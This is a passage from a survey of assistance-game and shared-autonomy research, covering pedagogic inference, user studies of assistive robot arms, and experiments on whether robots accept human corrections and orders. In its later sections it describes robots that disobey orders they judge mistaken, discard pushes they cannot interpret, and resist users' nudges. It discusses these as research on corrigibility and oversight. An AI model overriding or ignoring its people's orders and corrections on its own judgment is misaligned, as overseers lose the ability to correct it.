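If people don't teach, a robot that expects them to will draw conclusions from choices that weren't meant as lessons. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would always cross the grass to show this. If the person happens to take the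 pavement, a robot that expects a teacher will wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to grass being allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain of it, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed and the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot is now wrongly certain that it is forbidden.

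Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game with a shared payoff. Pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A teaching human and a pragmatic robot.
2. A teaching human and a literal robot.
3. A human who isn't teaching and a literal robot.
4. A human who isn't teaching and a pragmatic robot.

The proof has three steps. A person who is teaching does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. By the definition of teaching, a person with a literal robot does at least as well when she teaches as when she doesn't. A person who isn't teaching does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is by definition her best partner. A robot that is unsure whether a person is teaching therefore risks less by assuming that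 she isn't.

They then tested the theory on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from sixty people online. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants simply played. Others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would also earn the points that person scored. The robot had to work out which of the eight possible combinations of safe and penalised colours was correct.

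As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the teachers, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its failure with real teachers comes from how they depart from the model.

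Part of the reason is that only 70 per cent of the people who were supposed to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal robot's. They attribute the rest to departures from the models that nobody has identified.

A better model of people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan construct nine observations for which one model is four times as good as another at predicting behaviour from goals, yet worse at inferring goals from behaviour. (The likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.148, once one corrects an exponent in the printed proof.)

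The safety purpose is diluted in their work. By the "safer" assumption, they mean the one that does less damage if it is wrong. They want robots to learn objectives because designers specify them badly, and they don't discuss loss of control. Their robot also reports only the most probable goal and discards the rest of its belief, so no uncertainty remains to guide its actions.

### Four players and a pile of blocks

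Fisac returned to the question in July 2026 with Elle Lazarski in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They ask how much a robot can learn from one action and build the robot's interpretation of that action from four levels of player.

| Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| H0 | A person who pursues her goal as if she were alone |
| R1 | A robot that assumes the person is H0, updates its belief and replies accordingly |
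| H2 | A person who predicts R1's reply to each action and chooses with that in mind |
| R3 | A robot that assumes the person is H2 and gives the best reply |

Only R3 acts in the world. It simulates the other three in order to interpret what the real person does.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

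If she wants the wide shape, a side block is her only good move. If she wants the L, side and top are equally good, and H0 picks each with equal probability. A side block is therefore twice as likely under the wide shape as under the L. If R1 began with belief b in the wide shape, seeing a side block raises that belief to 2b/(1 + b) by Bayes' rule. Even a person who never makes a mistake can't raise it further with one action, and Lazarski and Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. The literal robot on the pavement reached this ceiling, since 2b/(1 + b) is two thirds when b is one half.

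Suppose R1 begins with a belief of 0.2 in the wide shape and the person wants that shape. She has two possible moves:

- If she places a side block, R1's belief rises only to one third. It still thinks the L more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the L.
- If she places a block on top, R1 becomes certain that she wants the L and completes it with a side block.

When b is below one third, the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, the L. The ceiling is then below one half, so the robot builds the L whatever she does.

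H2 escapes by considering how R1 would reply. Lazarski and Fisac let the simulated R1 make occasional mistakes, more often when its options look similar in value. With b at 0.2 and R1's own rationality coefficient at 1, H2 can expect these points from each move:

| | Side block | Top block |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the L now has a reason to prefer the top block, since it removes R1's doubt and makes a mistake less likely. The side block then signals the wide shape. When R3 sees a side block, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and adds another to complete it. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, this works from any starting belief short of certainty.

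But the signal is weak. If the simulated R1 never made mistakes, both moves would be worth the same to her under either goal, so R3 would learn nothing from her choice. With the numbers above, R3's belief after a side block reaches only 0.42 if it assumes her β is 2, so it still builds the L. If it assumes a β of 3, the belief reaches 0.53, just enough to change its choice. The method therefore needs a person who reliably notices small advantages.

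Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game exactly when every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by signalling. They can check these conditions and compute the answer about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal. The office-supply game falls outside this class because the human loses a little reward by making one of each item.

They describe the literal robot as incorrigible in the short term and the pragmatic one as corrigible, which they call "a key requirement for robust alignment and long-term safety", citing the Wiener essay that opens the 2016 paper. They use the term more narrowly than usual. The literal robot is incorrigible because it misunderstands the person, whereas the robot in the off-switch debate resists correction to protect its goal. The game also has no off switch. In the limiting case, the pragmatic robot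 becomes certain of the goal after one action, so a person who slips can't correct the mistake. Even so, this work preserves the safety purpose of assistance games, because the goal is hidden from the robot, the robot changes course when the person corrects it, and the stated reason is long-term safety.

Their reply to Milli and Dragan is that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. It also avoids the literal robot's overconfidence. The block example makes it possible to compare the two positions. If one person in five wants the wide shape, and the robot knows this, the pair builds the right shape at these rates:

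| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who isn't teaching | 80% | 60% |
| Person who teaches perfectly | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the L, so it satisfies the majority but never the person who wants the wide shape. The pragmatic robot always gives her what she wants, but when people aren't teaching, it misreads half of those who want the L. The figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking and support Lazarski and Fisac's claim about control. Which robot is better depends on whether the average result matters more than every person being able to get what she wants. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so the evidence from real teachers still favours the literal robot.

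### Learning a convention over many rounds

All of these solutions require the players to reason about each other before they act. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the players adapt over repeated play. They measure success by assistance regret, which is (1 − 1/e) times what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players earned.

Their algorithms keep this regret to roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the regret falls to roughly √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

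The factor 1 − 1/e arises because the problem is submodular. Choosing a policy for the assistant means choosing one reply to each human action, and each extra reply adds less when the assistant already has many good ones. Efficient methods for submodular problems can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the best value. The human's algorithm uses such a method to plan for both players and rarely changes its plan. The assistant runs a standard learning routine separately for each human action, which lets it catch up after each change.

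The proof that no efficient algorithm can do better uses a simple kind of game. For example, a person might have three buttons and a machine might offer many services, each of which meets some of her possible needs. The buttons only send signals, so the best policy assigns them the three services that together meet the most needs. This is the maximum coverage problem, and in 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

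The positive results have two important limits. First, the human also has to follow an algorithm, and no person is likely to carry out its calculations. Second, the sequence of preferences has to be fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what people want. If preferences can change in response to what the players do, an adversary can make the players lose a constant amount per round forever. With two human actions and at least three possible preferences, that loss is at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round.

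Ananthakrishnan and colleagues present their work as a problem of coordination between players who share a goal but lack a common language, with human–assistant interaction and emergent communication as examples. They don't give safety as a reason for the work, and they mention misalignment only in their review of earlier research, though one of their funders also supported Russell's center. Their assistant never sees the goal and keeps no belief about it. It learns from the reward it receives, which the 2016 game ruled out. Nothing in the model makes the assistant ask or wait, so the safety purpose is diluted.

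### More than one person

When a robot serves several people with different goals, the players no longer all share the same payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise these people's combined payoff, which gives each person a reason to exaggerate their preferences. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that any procedure nobody can gain by manipulating must let one person choose, restrict the outcome to two options, or choose at random between procedures of these kinds.

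In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) offer a way around the theorem. If people's demonstrations are real work that earns them something, they lose some of those earnings by lying. When that work matters enough compared with what the robot does later, each person does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Even a modest stake in the work reduces manipulation. In a vote among three people over three options, giving their own choices the same weight as the outcome cut the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

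Both papers start from value alignment and the benefit of AI to society, and neither mentions loss of control. In the first, the robot can hand control to one of the people for a round to learn what she prefers. It still defers to people, but it does so to reach a fair compromise between them, so the safety purpose is redirected. In the second, the people work first and the robot then acts alone, so the safety purpose is diluted.

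## User studies of robots that share control with a person

The theory of assistance games relies mostly on simulated people, but roboticists had been testing helpful robots on real users for years before 2016, and their models already contained much of the assistance game. In this field, called shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot's planning adds to her commands. The need is clearest for people who can't use their own arms well. An assistive robot arm can move its hand in six ways, three directions and three rotations, but a joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch which movements it controls. The robot could do much of this work if it could identify what she was reaching for.

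### A helper that the person ignores

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal it can't see and chooses actions that lower the total cost of reaching it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed the idea in a 2014 journal article with the same title. In their model, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and keeps it until the task ends. The person and the assistant take turns and work towards the same objective. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, and it can usually choose to do nothing.

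The hidden goal, the belief and the shared payoff therefore all predate the 2016 paper. But the person in this model is part of the environment. She follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each goal, so she never acts to inform the assistant. Fern and colleagues call her "oblivious" to it.

The assistant updates its belief about the person's goal by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. It scores its options by their average value over the possible goals, as if it would know the goal from the next step onwards. This shortcut gives no value to asking a question, but the assistant may still hold back, because doing nothing often scores best when its belief is spread over many goals.

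Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant is as hard as solving general POMDPs, even in a deterministic world. They obtain a stronger guarantee for an assistant that only makes offers, which the person can accept or ignore without penalty. If it always makes the offer that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, each refusal rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, it makes at most three wrong offers.

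Twelve computer science students tested the full approach in two games. In one, they crossed a grid to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door at every step unless the assistant had already opened the right one. With the better of two versions of the assistant, they took 339 actions, while a perfect player would have needed at least 750 alone. In the other game, they cooked one of eight recipes and took 1,175 actions with the better version, while a perfect player would have needed at least 3,188 alone. Because the comparison is with a perfect player, the study probably understates the savings, but nobody played without help. In the door game, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent of the actions, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. The real one saved 55 per cent on average.

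In the kitchen, the version that acted more readily saved 64 per cent of the actions. The other tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, and saved 54 per cent. Waiting has a drawback here, as it does in the off-switch game. Fern and colleagues also barred the assistant from pouring ingredients because nobody can undo it. That rule protects the person whatever the assistant believes. Otherwise, her freedom to ignore the assistant serves to improve performance, since an offer that she can refuse does her no harm. The work was motivated by practical uses, from sorting email to helping people with disabilities.

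### Two ways to reach for one of two objects

Anca Dragan, later a co-author of the 2016 paper on assistance games, published *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* with Siddhartha Srinivasa in 2013. In policy blending, the robot predicts a single goal and plans its own motion towards it. An arbitration function then sets the weight of this plan relative to the person's command. In the simplest form, the arm's motion is c times the robot's plan plus (1 − c) times the person's command, where c is the robot's confidence. When c is zero, the person has full control. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that policy blending covers many older methods, including robots that take over completely once they are sure of the goal.

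Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, replaced the single prediction with a belief over all the goals. Their robot updates this belief from the person's joystick input and adds the motion that most reduces the expected remaining cost. Finding the best motion exactly is intractable, so they use hindsight optimization, as Fern and colleagues did. The robot computes the cost of reaching each goal as if it knew that goal, then averages the costs, weighted by its belief. In the experiments, the robot also assumed that the person would let go of the joystick and let it finish alone, so it did not have to predict her later commands.

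Suppose a cup and a block stand 60 cm apart, and the robot's hand is 40 cm in front of the point midway between them, which puts it 50 cm from each. The robot assigns each object an equal probability of being the person's goal. When the hand is far from both objects, the cost model pulls it equally strongly toward each, so the robot averages two full-speed velocities, one toward the cup and one toward the block. The sideways parts cancel, and the hand moves forward at 0.8 of full speed. A blending robot whose confidence falls to zero beyond 30 cm from the nearest object does nothing here, so the person has to move the arm forward herself.

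When the hand is exactly between the objects, the two arrows cancel and neither robot helps. If the person then pushes the hand 5 cm to the right, it is 25 cm from the block and 35 cm from the cup. In the model, the probability of a command given a goal falls exponentially with the cost left to reach that goal. If each centimetre costs 0.1, this push is e (about 2.7) times as likely if she wants the block as if she wants the cup, so the probability the robot assigns to the block rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

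| Position of the hand | Belief that she wants the block | Blending | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm in front of the midpoint | 0.50 | No help | Adds forward motion at 0.8 of full speed |
| Midway between the objects | 0.50 | No help | Adds nothing |
| 5 cm to the right of midway | 0.73 | Gives its own plan a weight of 0.17 | Adds rightward motion at 0.46 of full speed |

The robot has to infer the person's goal from their joystick input alone. If it also counted its own movements as evidence, moving towards a likely goal would make that goal seem even more likely.

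A known flaw of blending is that nothing checks the combined motion. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the robot plans to go right, the average can go straight into it. Yet blending is closer than hindsight optimization to the idea that doubt should produce deference, because an unsure robot leaves the arm to the person. Under hindsight optimization, the robot acts on the average of the possible goals, which is what Russell says a machine does when it can't learn any more. It never asks the person anything, because its calculation assumes it will learn their goal at the next step anyway. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since earlier research suggested that people find it frustrating when a machine keeps consulting them. They also penalized the robot for departing from the person's command, but for the sake of comfort, since users seemed to prefer keeping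 control.

Like Fern's model, this one assumes that the person acts as though she had no help. The 2015 paper ends with the hope of dropping this assumption by turning the model into a stochastic game (also called a Markov game). The assistance game of 2016 is such a game, but the longer version of the paper that Javdani and colleagues wrote in 2017 neither uses nor cites it.

### Faster robots that people did not always prefer

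For the first user study, Javdani and colleagues recruited ten people with experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm, once with blending and once with hindsight optimization. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. They noticed the difference in speed but felt more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average answer was 2.9. With so few people, this preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant acknowledged that the more helpful robot was quicker but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

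The result surprised the researchers because earlier work, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, had found that people would give up some control for speed. Joystick recordings suggest one reason preferences were split. People who preferred blending often pushed against the movements of the hindsight optimization robot. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and made only small corrections. One never pushed the joystick in one direction, because the robot always moved that way by itself. So some people adapted to the robot, contrary to the model's assumption. The assistance game allows for adaptation, but its theorists mainly expected people to adapt by teaching the robot, whereas these users adapted by doing less themselves.

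Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. Twenty-three able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 used a one-button joystick to line up a fork, held by a robot arm, with one of three bites of food. The arm was a commercial model made for disabled users. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

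Hindsight optimization beat both blending and direct control on success rate, time, joystick movement and mode switches. It took 18.5 seconds on average. Blending was no better than direct control on success, time or mode switches. The blending robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because its estimate of the goal was still too uncertain. The hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start.

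This time, people ranked hindsight optimization significantly above blending, but their sense of control still fell with every increase in autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest method and needed the least input, yet participants tended to rank it below direct control, which was the slowest and needed the most. Many complained that they couldn't choose their food. One said that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". They cared more about getting the right bite than about speed, and a robot that ignores the hidden goal can't provide that.

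The feeding study also shows what happens when the robot's list of goals is wrong. The camera sometimes located a bite slightly inaccurately, and when people tried to nudge the fork to the right place, the robot kept moving it back, though some people managed the adjustment anyway. The robot's belief included only targets from the camera, so nudging could not make it assign any probability to the true position. Carey's objection to the off-switch game also concerned a machine whose model leaves out the truth. Here the result was only a missed bite. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such struggles and reduce its help.

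Five of the eight participants who failed with full autonomy criticised the algorithm, while only two of the nineteen who failed under direct control criticised their own performance. With the two shared methods, people didn't blame the robot, even when it had misaligned the fork. That may make a robot more pleasant to use, but people who don't notice its mistakes are less likely to correct them.

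In a third study, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the lids. The robot had to predict which box the person would take next and choose a different one. One version followed a fixed order, one committed to a box once it was 50 per cent confident of the person's goal, and one used hindsight optimization.

| | Fixed order | Predict, then commit | Hindsight optimization |
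|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials in which hand and robot came within 8 cm | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight optimization was the slowest, partly because it kept replanning, but it was the only version that never came too close to the person. People also spent less time waiting for the robot, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62 under the fixed order. Participants didn't rate any method significantly higher than the others, but they gave lower ratings after a near collision. Giving way to the person made the robot physically safer, though Javdani and colleagues measured collisions as part of how smoothly person and robot worked together.

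In all three studies, the participants could do the tasks with their own hands. People who depend on an assistive arm may value speed and control differently. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2012 study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which users preferred more control when completion times hardly differed.

### After the assistance game

After 2016, some researchers, including Dragan, worked on both shared autonomy and assistance games, but the methods often stayed separate. In 2018 Dragan, Siddharth Reddy and Sergey Levine published *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) groups that paper with copilots that combine a person's commands with an AI's corrections, and discusses assistance games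 separately. The copilots keep the person in the loop mainly for performance, so that the pair does well despite the person's mistakes.

Newman's (2024) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, brings the two fields closer. Newman defines assistive robotics as a value alignment problem and describes it in terms of the people involved, the space they work in, and the timing of the robot's actions relative to theirs. One of his two advisers was Henny Admoni, a co-author of the feeding study.

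These values are personal preferences about household chores, such as how to set a table or load a dishwasher. Researchers often learn such preferences by showing people imaginary situations and asking which option they would choose. Newman argues that a robot should learn them during the task from what people naturally do, including where they look, how they move a joystick and what they correct. In one example, the robot puts an object in the wrong place in a cupboard and the person moves it. The robot infers that she wants blue objects on the bottom shelf and places the next similar one correctly.

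The background chapter has a section on solving such rearrangement tasks with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The later chapters rely on large pretrained models that process images and text, and on a small linear model that adapts quickly to one person. So assistance games supply the vocabulary and a formal way to state the problem, while most of the learning method comes from elsewhere. The robot is unsure of the person's preferences and accepts her corrections, but the thesis presents this as a way to give each person the help she likes, so the purpose shifts from safety to comfort.

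People who get constant help may become dependent on it and lose skill, a problem that none of the earlier studies measured. To address it, Wang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins University built a system that coaches people to fly racing drones and aims to have them fly well once the help stops. As in blending, the drone follows a weighted mix of the learner's command and that of an expert AI pilot. A neural network sets the weight, from no help to complete override, based on the drone's situation and an estimate of the learner's skill.

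The paper cites assistance games but departs from them because the coach and the learner want different things. The learner wants to fly well now and would accept more help. The coach's objective is what Wang and colleagues call the value of independence, which is how well the learner would perform from this moment if the coach left. The coach knows the learner's goal but not her skill, whereas in an assistance game the goal is hidden. The paper borrows some of its vocabulary from assistance games, including the idea of a belief about something only one side can reveal, but argues against them as a model.

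Wang and colleagues train the coach on simulated learners. These learners choose better actions more reliably as their skill grows, and their skill changes at random after successes and failures. This makes the learner part of the environment again, as in Fern's model, so the game becomes a POMDP. In training, the coach earns a reward whenever the learner's skill rises. With real people, it estimates their skill from how fast they pass through each gate.

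In the user study, 33 people practised in a simulator for about 40 minutes. Each had one of three AI coaches and flew alone before and after the training.

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' coach | −27.9% | −3.5 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | −11.3% (not significant) | −2.0 |
| Copilot that corrects as little as possible | −6.2% (not significant) | −1.1 (not significant) |

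The new coach did best on both measures, but with eleven people in each group, the differences between it and the other coaches weren't statistically significant. No group practised without an AI, so the study can't separate coaching from ordinary practice. Learners with the new coach were less inclined to say that their coach had intervened too much.

This paper's motive is closer to AI safety than that of any other study here. Wang and colleagues connect over-reliance with "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as people hand more over to AI. But their coach has no uncertainty about the goal, and it decides how much control the learner gets. By the three tests, the original mechanism is diluted, because the learner regains authority on the grounds that flying alone builds her skill, and the coach can take it away again. A skilled pilot is presumably better able to take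 over from a machine that fails, but the study did not test whether learners could recognise and overrule a coach that was wrong.

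## Experiments on whether robots give way to correction

Under shared control, the person steers the whole time. A household robot would do much of its work alone, and a person would step in only when something looked wrong. The off-switch game predicts that a robot unsure of its goal has reason to let the person intervene. From 2017, several of the game's inventors and their colleagues tried more ordinary kinds of correction on real and simulated robots. The person might push the robot's arm, give it an order, or have written its reward function long before the robot met its current situation.

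### A push as evidence about the goal

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a woman's mug to the table, high enough that the mug would break if it fell, and she pushes the arm down. Engineers have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a standard method, the arm behaves like a spring. It gives while she pushes and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing for the rest of the task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about how she wants the task done.

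Their model is close to an assistance game. The reward parameter θ is a set of weights on features of the motion, such as the cup's height or its distance from a laptop. Only the person knows the weights, and the reward falls with the effort she puts into pushing. However, she pushes as though the robot will know her goal from the next moment on, so she corrects it without trying to teach it.

This is a POMDP, and no solver could handle it while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a single best estimate of θ. When it feels a push, it bends its planned path smoothly in that direction and assumes that the bent path is the one she wants. It then adds up each feature along both paths and applies this rule:

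new θ = old θ + α × (features of the path she wants − features of the planned path)

Suppose height is the only feature, its weight starts at 0, and α is 0.01. If the heights along the planned path add up to 400 and those along the bent path to 300, the new weight is 0.01 × (300 − 400) = −1. Height now lowers a path's reward, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

In the derivation, α is the variance of the robot's prior over θ, so a robot that is less sure of its starting goal changes it more after the same push. Under the approximation behind the rule, a push moves the robot's estimate but never narrows its belief. An identical push therefore moves the estimate just as far the tenth time as the first. Yudkowsky feared that a robot would become so certain that it stopped responding, and this robot avoids that only because the approximation is crude.

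Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the learning arm and an ordinary impedance-controlled arm. They had two attempts with each arm at each of three tasks: making the arm keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. Because people's preferences differ, the researchers chose the goals. They showed participants the desired motion and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. With the learning arm, participants used significantly less force and pushed for less time, and the motion came closer to the desired one. The survey scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were less uniform.

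| Survey item | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are significant and the last two aren't. People found the learning arm much more helpful but no more predictable, and one said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". This matters for safety because people can't easily notice that a robot has learned the wrong thing if they can't tell what it has learned.

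Both arms gave way when a person pushed them, but only the learning arm changed its plan. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to learn in order to save people effort, so their work redirects the safety purpose of assistance games. Their paper cites neither the 2016 paper nor "The Off-Switch Game", although Dragan co-wrote all three. It instead cites the shared-autonomy work of Javdani and colleagues and reuses their assumption that the robot will learn the goal at the next step.

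### Goals that the robot cannot represent

In every task of that study, the robot already tracked the feature that the person wanted to change. If it tracked only the cup's height and she twisted the cup upright, her twist would also move the cup up or down a little, and the update rule would count this as a preference about height. The arm would then make an unwanted change in height, which she would also have to correct.

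Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that a full belief over goals wouldn't prevent this. Bayes' rule shifts probability towards whichever goal explains the push best, even if none explains it well. Carey's objection to the off-switch game rests on the same problem.

Their remedy uses β, a measure of how reliably a person picks the better option. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, while Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with θ. If one of the goals the robot considers explains what the person did, the robot infers that goal and a high β. If the person's behaviour looks random under all of them, the robot estimates a low β for each, which suggests that the person's real goal isn't among them.

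For pushes, the robot needs an estimate quickly, so it compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (strength of the actual push² − strength of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on her effort. Suppose she pushes with strength 5. If a push of 4.8 would have lowered the cup just as much, the difference between the squares of the two strengths is 1.96, and she probably meant to lower it. If a push of 1 would have been enough, most of her effort went into something the robot doesn't track, the difference is 24, and β is about twelve times lower.

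The robot then multiplies the change in θ by a factor between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that its own features explain the push. At 1 the rule is the same as before, and at 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this factor on pushes from twelve people whose intentions they had assigned.

They first tested the general idea on demonstrations in which twelve people guided the arm by hand. When people tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot tracked, the robot had high confidence in the right goal in ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which it didn't track, it had low confidence in every goal. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that these people cared about the laptop.

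A second group of twelve people corrected a moving arm by pushing it. The robot tracked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks.

| | Feature tracked | Feature not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, compared with the older rule | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Wandering of the robot's weights | No significant difference | Significantly less |

Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate the new robot significantly higher on understanding what they wanted or on doing the task their way. This is not surprising, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but can't teach it that a person wants the cup upright.

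The important question for deference is what the robot should do when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues say the answer depends on the setting. If the robot and a person are handling an object together, the robot could stop and ask for clarification. If it is working near a person who only occasionally corrects it, it could discard the correction and carry on. The arm in the study did roughly the latter. It yielded physically to the person's hand, but the less confident it was in its interpretation of a push, the less it changed its plan.

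That default is sensible for a coffee cup but would be wrong for an off switch, because evidence that the robot has misunderstood the person would make it less responsive to her. This dilutes the safety purpose, even though the robot represents a richer kind of uncertainty than the 2017 arm did. Bobu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper only as a way to model a person who reasons about the robot's response, and they leave that reasoning out of their own work.

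*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by the 2017 team, addresses a related problem. There the robot can learn the person's goal, but her pushes are noisy, so it again has to avoid learning things she didn't mean.

### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

An order is easier to follow than a push because it names a complete action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot one order per round and a robot that decides whether to follow it. Both earn the same reward, but only the human knows θ, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage is its expected extra reward over a robot that always obeys.

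The robot can do better than the person because it draws on all her orders. Suppose someone orders a taxi route every day, weighing speed against cost, and one order in ten is a mistake. After fifty orders, a robot that infers her preferences may know them well enough to recognise the next mistake and take the route she would normally choose, while an obedient robot would take the route she ordered.

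Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on the mean of its belief never expects to do worse than an obedient one. The two do equally well in every round only if the human never errs. They also prove that as the robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth, it comes to follow only the correct orders. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, though it takes longer to learn from her orders.

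Each order teaches the robot a little about what the human wants, so it has less and less reason to obey. Milli and colleagues describe fully updated deference under another name, and they count it as a benefit as long as the robot's model is right.

They then give the robot a wrong model, such as one that misjudges how often the human errs. The robot that is best in theory, which averages over its belief about θ, can then act differently and do worse. A simpler robot can be safer in this case. It uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable, and acts the same whatever error rate it assumes. It also follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers θ from her orders would.

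Missing features do more damage. Suppose the taxi robot tracks only speed and cost, and can take a slow, expensive route, a fast, cheap one, or one that is middling on both. The passenger orders the middle route because it follows the river. No weighting of speed and cost makes that route strictly the best, so the robot will treat her order as a mistake every time.

In simulations with ten features, robots whose models lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have, but eventually reached the greatest possible advantage over a robot that simply followed orders. Hadfield-Menell writes in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete model will always have some probability of taking wrong actions, however long it learns.

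Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few. But Bobu and colleagues found that a richer set of goals makes it harder for the robot to notice that the right one is missing, because some wrong goal will usually fit what the person did. The findings are compatible, because Milli and colleagues' simulations added the extra features to a set that already contained all the true ones. In a real home, nobody would know whether the set was complete.

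As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey for a fixed number of rounds at the start, while it checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action itself if that order had been the first. A robot with the right features should nearly always choose the same action. If its choices differ from the orders too often, the robot keeps obeying from then on. With ten trial rounds, this robot did better in simulation than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

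The two groups built similar detectors for when a robot can't explain a person's input, but chose opposite responses. Milli and colleagues' robot does what the person says, while Bobu and colleagues' robot sticks to its plan. Part of the reason is that a robot can carry out an order without understanding it, but has to use its features to work out what a push implies for the rest of the motion. Either robot could stop and ask, though, since that requires no such interpretation.

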